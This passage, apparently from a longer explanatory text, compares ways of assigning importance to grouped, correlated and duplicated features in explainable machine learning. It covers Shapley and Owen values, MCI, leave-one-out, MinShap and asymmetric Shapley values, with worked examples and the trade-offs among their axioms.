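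| Treatment of the ratio | Debt | Income | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate player | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grouped with debt | 1.5 (with ratio) | 0.5 | – |
| Grouped with income | 0.5 | 1.5 (with ratio) | – |
| Calculated inside the model | 1 | 1 | – |

Debt appears three times as important as income in the second row, and income three times as important as debt in the third. Both results give the same information about the applicant. A good solution here is to calculate the ratio inside the model, as with the product column earlier. This works for any column that the analyst can compute from the others, but not for a separately measured feature that overlaps with two groups.

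For those cases, the best reply is to report several groupings, as Jullum and colleagues suggest. Miroshnikov and colleagues do this systematically by moving the cut-off up the clustering tree, with each height giving a coarser explanation. If the credits pass down the tree, the branches' credits always add up to the credit of the group they came from, so the totals are consistent across levels.

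Comparing unrelated groupings requires more care. Naudot and colleagues warn that each division of the features defines its own game, so scores from different divisions are not directly comparable. If a feature scores 0.3 in a game with three groups and 0.2 in a game with six, it isn't necessarily less important in the second. But an analyst can check whether a conclusion holds within each game. If payment history ranks first under every reasonable grouping, that conclusion doesn't depend on which one the analyst chooses. If it ranks first under only one, the analyst should report the disagreement.

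### Detail inside a group

A group value can't show which members of the group mattered. In the insurance example, personal information raised the prediction for the single mother, but the group value doesn't show whether her long drive to work, her two young drivers or something else was responsible. Effects inside a group can also cancel. If one feature raises a prediction by 5 points and another in the same group lowers it by 5, the group's credit is 0 in an additive model with independent features, although both features affected the result.

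The Owen value divides the group's credit among its members by applying the Shapley method first between groups and then within them. The members' credits add up to the group value. The calculation remains manageable because it never considers coalitions that contain parts of two different groups. Exact copies still receive equal shares of their group's credit, so each column looks weak on its own, but the group total is available and the copies no longer affect the credit given to other features.

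Grouping features can violate the symmetry axiom. Naudot and colleagues note that the Owen value can give different credits to interchangeable features if they are in different groups. With D and E grouped, D and E receive 1/4 each and F receives 1/2, although all three are interchangeable in v. An analyst who publishes the divided credits needs to publish the groups as well, because a reader might otherwise conclude that the model relied twice as much on F as on D or E.

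Grouping can also hide a feature that deserves separate attention. The personal information group in the car insurance example contains gender along with age, income, education and other features, so we can't tell from the group's value how much gender contributed. An auditor could make gender a fourth player and keep the rest of the personal information together, which would only raise the number of coalitions from 8 to 16.

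## What a redundant feature should receive

Grouping a column with its copy gives the pair one joint score. People often want a score for each column as well, so they must decide how much credit a redundant column should receive. The question arises even in a game with two players, B and C, that are copies of each other. Either one alone is worth 1, and the two together are still worth 1.

A copy therefore contributes 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. The Shapley value averages these contributions. Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), proposed by Catav and colleagues, takes the largest, and MinShap takes the smallest. Leave-one-out counts only what a feature adds when all the others are already present. Asymmetric Shapley values average over selected orders. Here B causes C, so the only order used is the one in which B joins first.

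| Rule | B | C | What it gives up | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | None of the four axioms, but a copy lowers the original's score | How can we divide the total without favouring either column? |
| MCI | 1 | 1 | Efficiency and additivity | What is the most this column can add to any set of others? |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | Efficiency | What would we lose by removing only this column? |
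| MinShap | 0 | 0 | Efficiency and additivity | Does this column add something to every set of others? |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, B first | 1 | 0 | Symmetry | What does each column add once its causes are known? |

Researchers designed MCI, MinShap and leave-one-out for games in which v(S) measures how well the features in S predict the target over a whole dataset, for example by the share of its variance they explain. With enough data, adding a feature never lowers this predictive power, but it can raise or lower a single prediction. All five rules take v as given, and under the interventional value function, v would depend on which of the two columns the model uses.

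### Half each

B and C are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency give each column 1/2. Williamson and Feng, quoted in *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023), defend this result on the grounds that earlier measures gave two collinear features a score of zero even when each predicted the outcome on its own, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score.

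The equal split also arises without Shapley's formula. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) transform correlated features into independent ones, measure the importance of each independent feature, and pass it back to the original features according to how strongly they are related to it. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ and a target equal to x₁, this method gives x₁ a score of 1 − ρ²/2 and x₂ a score of ρ²/2. The Shapley values of the explained variance are the same, and both scores approach 1/2 as the features become copies.

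The main objection to splitting credit equally is dilution, since 20 copies sharing a total of 1 would each score only 0.05. A defender can reply that the score is a share, which shrinks when more columns divide the total. This reply is fair if the reader can see which columns are sharing, but most charts of SHAP values don't show this. Under the Banzhaf value, the total can shrink too, because two copies get 1/2 each but three get only 1/4 each, which lowers their total from 1 to 3/4.

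### Full credit for each

The MCI of feature i is its largest marginal contribution to any coalition:

MCI(i) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Catav and colleagues developed it for scientists who use a model to study the world. An engineer checking a model wants to know which of several correlated genes the model uses. For a scientist studying a disease, those genes carry the same information and are equally important, and measuring another one shouldn't make the rest less important.

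MCI follows from three conditions. A feature's importance must be at least what it adds to all the others, removing other features from the table must never raise it, and the scores must be the smallest that satisfy these two conditions. Together, the three conditions make the importance of a feature i equal to its largest contribution to any coalition. Let S be the coalition to which i contributes most, and remove every feature outside S except i. By the first condition, the importance of i in this smaller table is at least its contribution to S. By the second, restoring the removed features can't lower it. The third rules out anything larger.

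The proof that adding a copy changes no existing score is also short. Suppose we add C, a copy of B. Every old coalition is still available, so no feature's maximum can fall. A maximum could rise only because of a coalition S that contains C. For any existing feature other than B, replacing C with B in S changes neither the value of S nor the value of S with that feature added, so the same contribution was already available before we added C. B itself contributes nothing to a coalition that contains C. The old scores are therefore unchanged, and C gets the same score as B by symmetry.

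A drawback of MCI is that its scores no longer add up to the features' combined value. Twenty copies of a feature score 1 each, for a sum of 20, although together they are worth 1. An analyst therefore can't read an MCI score as a share of a total, or add several scores to find what those features are worth together.

Catav and colleagues tested MCI on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients and compared each ranking with genes already known to be related to the disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the top three genes scored 1.00 under MCI and 0.77 under the Shapley value. Scoring each gene on its own also gave 1.00, so the test doesn't show that taking a maximum over coalitions was necessary. When the researchers duplicated the top gene three times, its MCI rank stayed the same, but under the Shapley value the gene that had been third replaced it in first place.

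MCI's protection covers only exact copies. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features. Each adds 1 unit of explained variance, whether or not the other is known, so each has an MCI of 1. Adding the column x₃ = x₁ − x₂ provides no new information, but it doubles the MCI of x₁. Because x₃ is independent of the target, it explains no variance alone, but x₁ and x₃ together determine x₂, so x₁ adds 2 units when x₃ is already known.

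Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose a measure that avoids this. They remove everything that depends on xᵢ from the other features, while keeping the rest of their information. The importance of xᵢ is what it adds to these transformed features. In the example, removing the dependence on x₁ from the other columns leaves only the information in x₂, whether or not x₃ is included, so x₁ scores 2 − 1 = 1 in both cases. For the copies B and C, removing one from the other leaves nothing, so each still scores 1.

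The argument is that the transformed features and xᵢ together contain all the information in the table. A column computed from the others adds nothing to this total or to the part that is independent of xᵢ, so the difference between them doesn't change. Janssen and colleagues prove this for jointly normal data, where linear regression can remove the dependence completely. With other data, their method may leave some dependence or destroy useful information. It needs far fewer models than MCI, which in principle requires one for every coalition, but neither method's scores sum to the value of the full feature set.

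Another of their criticisms is that MCI can reward a feature unrelated to the target. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) give an example in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher has data on gum chewing and earache but not on smoking. Earache alone does not help to predict cancer. Among people who chew gum, however, those without earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache helps to predict cancer once gum chewing is known, and MCI counts that contribution in full.

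### Nothing for either

Leave-one-out, which statisticians call LOCO (leave out covariates), measures how much worse predictions become without a feature:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer the leave-one-out score to the Shapley value partly because its meaning is clear. A Shapley value of 7.2 has no obvious interpretation, whereas a leave-one-out score of 7.2 is the increase in prediction error after removing the feature. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts this kind of score with how well a feature predicts on its own, which can be high even if the feature adds nothing to the others. B and C each have a leave-one-out score of 0 and a standalone score of 1.

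Both zeros are correct, since removing either column alone loses nothing, but removing B and C together loses everything. As with Shapley values, the analyst has to recalculate the scores after each removal, and the remaining copy then scores 1.

*MinShap*, by Zheng and Raskutti, also aims to find features that the others make unnecessary. Its example is the chain described earlier, which runs from X₁ through X₂ and X₃ to the target. The table shows how much variance each feature explains when it joins a coalition.

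| Order of joining | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Smallest (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest (MCI) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

MinShap credits only X₃ and gives 0 to X₁ and X₂, which add nothing once X₃ is known. Leave-one-out gives the same three scores here. MCI credits all three features, and its scores sum to 6 although the total is 3.

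Zheng and Raskutti prove that MinShap and leave-one-out give zero to the same features under null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to a coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. A feature whose minimum contribution is 0 then adds nothing to the full set of other features, so its leave-one-out score is also 0. The earache example violates this condition because earache adds nothing alone but adds something after gum.

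A more extreme violation occurs when the target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coin flips is heads. Together the flips determine the target, but neither alone gives any information about it, so both have a minimum of 0. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that features are independent only where the causal graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel.

If B and C are exact copies, the minimum is 0 for both, so an analyst who keeps only features with positive scores discards both, although one of them is needed. The paper avoids this by assuming that there is a single smallest set of features that predicts as well as the whole table. Copies violate this assumption because {B} and {C} are both such sets.

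MinShap's advantage over leave-one-out is that it selects features more consistently when data is limited. In simulations with 20 features and four kinds of model, Zheng and Raskutti measured how closely the selected features agreed between datasets, where 1 means complete agreement. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and leave-one-out between 0.67 and 0.74. Repeating leave-one-out on many subsamples raised its scores to between 0.72 and 1.00, but took much longer.

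### All of it for the cause

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, accept that symmetry is a reasonable starting point but reject it where the causes are known. If B determines C, they argue, one might want to give B all the credit. They use the random-order values described earlier, with the analyst choosing the weight on each order. With two players, if w is the weight on the order in which B comes first,

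φ(B) = w · [v({B}) − v(∅)] + (1 − w) · [v({B, C}) − v({C})]

For exact copies, this equals w, and C gets 1 − w. The analyst can therefore divide the total of 1 between B and C in any proportion, including giving all of it to one of them.

Causal knowledge is meant to settle the choice, but analysts must also decide which causes to put first. Frye and colleagues describe two approaches when B causes C: putting root causes first, which gives B all the credit, or putting immediate causes first, which gives it all to C.

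The order in which features are added can greatly change their scores. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before all the other features, sex received the largest score of any feature, because it also got credit for what it reveals about marital status, occupation and hours worked.

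The opposite order can help test for discrimination. In two simulated college admissions datasets, men were admitted far more often than women. In the first, this was only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so that gender received credit only for what department couldn't explain. Gender's score was zero in the first dataset and positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender credit in both, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases.

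Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would undo these benefits. Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation, but they also say the method solves the problem of copies. They write that if B causes its copy C, then C gets nothing and the other features keep the credit they had without C.

The second part of that claim depends on the weights. If the only rule is that B precedes C, A comes first in one of the three possible orders, compared with half of the orders without C. In the earlier AND example, A therefore gets 0.63 and B gets 0.36, instead of 0.495 each. C no longer gets a share of B's credit, but including it still shifts credit from B to A. Placing C after both A and B would restore the original scores.

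### Does correlation distort importance?

Verdinelli and Wasserman use the term "correlation distortion" for the way a feature's score depends on its correlation with other features as well as on its own role. In their view, it affects the Shapley value as much as it affects leave-one-out. The table shows the effect for a target equal to x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with correlation ρ.

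| Measure | x₁, ρ = 0.6 | x₂, ρ = 0.6 | x₁, ρ = 0.99 | x₂, ρ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Normalized leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When two features have a correlation of 0.99 and only one is in the formula, leave-one-out gives that feature almost no importance, while the Shapley value and MCI rate the other almost as important. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a normalized version of leave-one-out, which divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this recovers the square of the feature's coefficient, but for exact copies it becomes 0/0.

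They also consider an outcome that is the sum of d − 1 features, each multiplied by γ. Another feature, X₁, is an exact copy of all of them and has a large Shapley value even though it is not in the formula. They give this value as γ²d², which can't be right, because the features together explain a variance of only γ²(d − 1)². Dividing that equally among the d features gives each γ²(d − 1)²/d. With γ = 1 and d = 10, X₁ gets 8.1 out of 81. Their point still holds, since a feature outside the formula gets as much credit as those in it.

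To replace Shapley's axioms, they propose three of their own:

- A feature's importance is zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on it.
- Importance doesn't depend on how the feature is related to the others.
- In a linear model, importance is the square of the coefficient.

One measure that satisfies all three is the leave-one-out score that a feature would have if it were independent of the others. Like interventional credits, it relies on predictions for combinations of values that are rare or absent in the data. For exact copies, the data can't determine the measure because they don't show how the outcome depends on B and C separately, so any confidence interval would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it makes sense to say that a copy's importance can't be estimated, but add that the correct answer is "a matter of opinion".

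Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that importance needn't always ignore correlation. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap as predictors of house prices. Someone who wants to know what each feature uniquely adds would want this overlap to lower both scores, while neighbourhood, which adds something different, should keep a high score. Someone who only wants to know which features are useful predictors might not want the reduction, so whether correlation distorts the scores depends on their purpose.

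Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose one requirement for every measure, the minimal axiom. A feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the other features give. Leave-one-out satisfies this axiom under squared error when the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise. The Shapley value violates it by giving x₂ a score of 0.18 in the table.

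This requirement is less neutral than its name suggests. It suits someone choosing which columns to keep, but a scientist searching for every gene linked to a disease would not want a gene to receive zero just because another gene carries the same information. The axiom would give zero to both features in a pair of exact copies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. They suggest filtering out repeated features first or choosing one to represent each group, so the analyst still has to decide how to treat the copies.

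### Facts or purposes?

People who apply these rules to B and C start from the same values of v and disagree mostly about what the score is for. A company deciding whether to keep paying for column C can use leave-one-out, since a zero means it can cancel C as long as it keeps B. A scientist listing measurements related to a disease has a reason to use MCI and include both. If two sellers supplied the columns and must share one payment, the scores have to add up to the total, and the equal split is a natural choice.

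Du and colleagues similarly regard measures like leave-one-out as suitable for selecting, buying or compressing features, where overlapping information is redundant, but not for describing how correlated features carry a signal. Wasserman, one of Du's co-authors, had earlier recommended normalized leave-one-out for general use in work with Verdinelli. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes the same distinction for whole AI models. A model whose behaviour can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of others may still have a positive Shapley value, because the Shapley value shares rewards and doesn't identify which models can be removed without loss.

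Some disputes depend on facts, such as whether B causes C or whether a model uses B. No calculation from v alone can establish either fact, because v is the same for both copies in this game. An analyst who gives B all the credit therefore needs evidence from outside the game.

A single score also can't easily serve every purpose. Harel and colleagues prove that MCI conflicts with a requirement many people would expect to hold. If the global value function is the average of the value functions for single rows, global importance should be the average of the importance in those rows. Suppose B and C are interchangeable in one row, so B contributes 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. In another row both are needed, so B contributes 0 if first and 1 if second. B's largest contribution is 1 in each row, so its average MCI is 1. But in the averaged game B contributes 1/2 in either position,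 so its MCI is only 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both rows and in the averaged game.

Harel and colleagues' second theorem concerns the Shapley value. They require each feature to be as important in a model that predicts the target perfectly as it is in the data. If height is recorded in both centimetres and inches, the two columns are equally important in the data, but a perfect model may use only one. They conclude that Shapley values can meet the requirement only if every set of features has no value. The height example violates the requirement only if the unused column receives less credit than the used one, which happens under the interventional value function but not under the conditional one.

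If B and C form a single player, all five rules give that player 1. For features that are correlated but not identical, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the others in order of correlation and recording the group's leave-one-out score at each step. In their simulation, three features had pairwise correlations of 0.95, and the score rose as the group grew. Such a rise can mean that correlation had masked the features' importance, or that an added feature matters in its own right. The simulated outcome depended on two of the three features.
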